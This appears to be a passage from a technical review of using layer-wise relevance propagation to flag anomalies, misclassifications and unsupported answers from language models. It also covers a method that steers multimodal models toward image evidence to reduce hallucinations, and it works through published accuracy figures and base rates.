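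Suppose a clinic runs this detector on 10,000 images, of which 1% are anomalous. NERO catches 81 of the 100 anomalies, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal images, or 495. Only 81 of the 576 flags are right, about one in seven. In general, if *p* is the share of anomalous inputs, *m* the share of anomalies missed and *f* the share of normal inputs flagged:

share of flags that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

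With the same detector and threshold, the result depends heavily on *p*:

| Anomalous images among 10,000 | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 810 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 81 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The same network did worse on GastroVision, a harder dataset, with an FPR95 of 76.7%. At that rate, NERO would detect only 23 of every 100 anomalies. If 1% of the images were anomalous, about one in 22 flagged images would be an anomaly.

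Flagging can still save work when only one flag in seven is right. A doctor who checks the 576 flagged Kvasir-v2 images finds 81 anomalies, while 576 images picked at random would contain about six. Whether this is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check an image and how much harm a missed disease would cause.

The classifier got every anomaly in this test wrong, because it had no correct label for any of them. Some of the 495 normal images that NERO wrongly flagged as anomalies could also have been misclassified, but Chhetri and colleagues don't report how many were.

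### Predicting ordinary mistakes

The standard test for predicting mistakes comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel. They divided test images into those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong, then measured how well confidence separated the two groups. One could test relevance the same way, by scoring each image by its distance from the prototypes of its predicted class. Few studies have directly compared LRP with plain confidence in this way.

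Confidence is still the usual baseline. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the largest softmax probability as the most commonly used confidence score and adopts it. It introduces a training method that makes this score less overconfident.

*Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors* (2020) uses LRP to select the features for a detector of ordinary mistakes. It runs LRP on training images, starting from the correct class and using the αβ rule with α = 2. It then averages each channel's relevance over each class to find the features that matter most for that class. This doesn't test whether an input with unusual relevance is more likely to be misclassified.

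*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) addresses this question more directly. It looks for a small set of pixels that, when held constant, provably keeps the network's answer the same as long as the other pixels change only within set limits. For handwritten digits and traffic signs, it compares 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions per dataset. Explanation size was competitive with confidence at telling them apart. This suggests that explanations can carry information about errors, but LRP produces a different kind of explanation.

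Checking relevance probably misses some mistakes that checking confidence would catch. If the logits are 6 for "stop" and 5.9 for "speed limit", with all others far lower, confidence is only about 52%, which is a clear warning. But a detector that uses only the relevance for the "stop" logit might find nothing unusual, because it ignores the strong evidence for "speed limit". Conversely, a confident mistake based on unusual features might show up only in the relevance.

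### Detecting unsupported answers

Language models allow a more direct test. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question from a retrieved document. The answer may still contain something the document doesn't support, which is one form of hallucination. In *LRP4RAG*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) try to detect such answers from the document's relevance. For each token the model generates, they start LRP from that token's logit and record the relevance of every token in the document.

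The document tended to have slightly more relevance for supported answers than for unsupported ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on what it learned in training when it hallucinates. Flagging answers with low average relevance was about 60% accurate for Llama-7B and slightly less accurate for Llama-13B. Calling every Llama-13B answer supported would have been 59.7% accurate.

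They then condensed the relevance values into a list of fixed length and trained several classifiers on it. The table compares the best of these with the best other method for which they report accuracy:

| Model and dataset | Best relevance classifier | Best other method | Always choosing the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, RAGTruth | 69.2% | 61.6%, fine-tuned language model | 51.6% |
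| Llama-13B, RAGTruth | 69.9% | 64.9%, fine-tuned language model | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly-15k | 64.2% | 73.1%, hidden-state probe | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly-15k | 63.6% | 71.1%, hidden-state probe | not reported |

The strongest competitor to the relevance classifiers was the hidden-state probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations. It beat them by 7 to 9 points on Dolly-15k. The relevance classifiers led only on RAGTruth, where Hu and colleagues report no accuracy for the probe. The 69.2% for Llama-7B also comes from the best list length they tried, while nearby lengths gave 65.9% to 68.7%.

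The relevance classifier caught few of the errors on Dolly-15k, although its accuracy does not show this. Hu and colleagues count supported answers as the positive class, so their recall of 88.9% for Qwen2.5-3B is the share of supported answers that the classifier recognised. Their figures imply that it flagged only about 160 of the 735 unsupported answers (22%) and wrongly flagged about 140 supported ones.

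A second version of LRP4RAG did best on Dolly-15k, with accuracies of 77.2% and 76.2%. It keeps the 20% of the document's sentences with the highest relevance and asks the language model to choose the most important sentences. The model then checks whether the two selections agree with each other and whether each agrees with the answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from 77.2% with all three checks to 73.8% without the comparison between the selections, 71.5% without the check of the relevance-based selection against the answer, and 70.2% without the check of the model's own selection against the answer. Accuracy thus fell most when the only check that doesn't use LRP was removed. Hu and colleagues don't report how well that check works alone, so it is unclear how much relevance adds.

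Both versions are slow. The relevance classifier took about 14 seconds per answer, and the second version took 21 seconds. The LRP pass alone took about three times as long per token as generating the answer.

### Steering a model toward the evidence

Relevance can also help prevent errors without detecting them. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* applies this idea to models that answer questions about images or sound. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image had only about 10% of the relevance on average, and the text had the rest. The paper's method, called LIME (unrelated to an older explanation method of the same name), raises the image's share while the model generates its answer.

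Before each new token, LIME makes small changes to the keys and values in the attention layers, usually in seven steps, to minimise:

loss = −(1/n) Σ_i log s_i + λ · D

Here *s_i* is image token *i*'s share after a softmax over the relevance of all input tokens, and *n* is the number of image tokens. *D* measures how far the next-token probabilities have shifted from the original ones, and *λ* controls how strongly the method limits this shift. LIME discards the changes after each token, so the model's weights stay the same.

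On questions about whether a given object is in a photograph, LIME raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. In image descriptions, the share of sentences that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, compared with 46.1% for the best competing method. The descriptions also included slightly fewer of the objects that were there, 72% instead of 75.2%. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained less on the object questions, from 85.3% to 86.4%.

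To check that the gain came from the image's relevance, the researchers changed the target of the procedure and kept the other settings the same. They used questions about objects that were present:

| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| Raised for random tokens | 83.4% |
| Raised for all image tokens | 90.4% |
| Raised only for the object in question | 92.1% |
| Lowered for all image tokens | 82.7% |
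| Lowered only for the object in question | 79.8% |

This is good evidence that shifting the computation toward the image can correct answers, but not that low image relevance can identify a wrong answer in advance. LIME adjusts every answer, right or wrong, without flagging any as suspect. The researchers report that the imbalance tends to be greatest on wrong answers, but they don't measure how well it separates wrong answers from right ones.

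One could turn LIME into a detector by flagging answers that change under steering. In a sample of 100 questions whose correct answer was always "yes", steering corrected 23 of 34 wrong answers and made 2 of 66 right answers wrong. This rule would therefore have caught 68% of the errors with two false alarms, but any change from "no" to "yes" counted as a correction. A fair test would also need questions about absent objects, where the same change would be a new hallucination.
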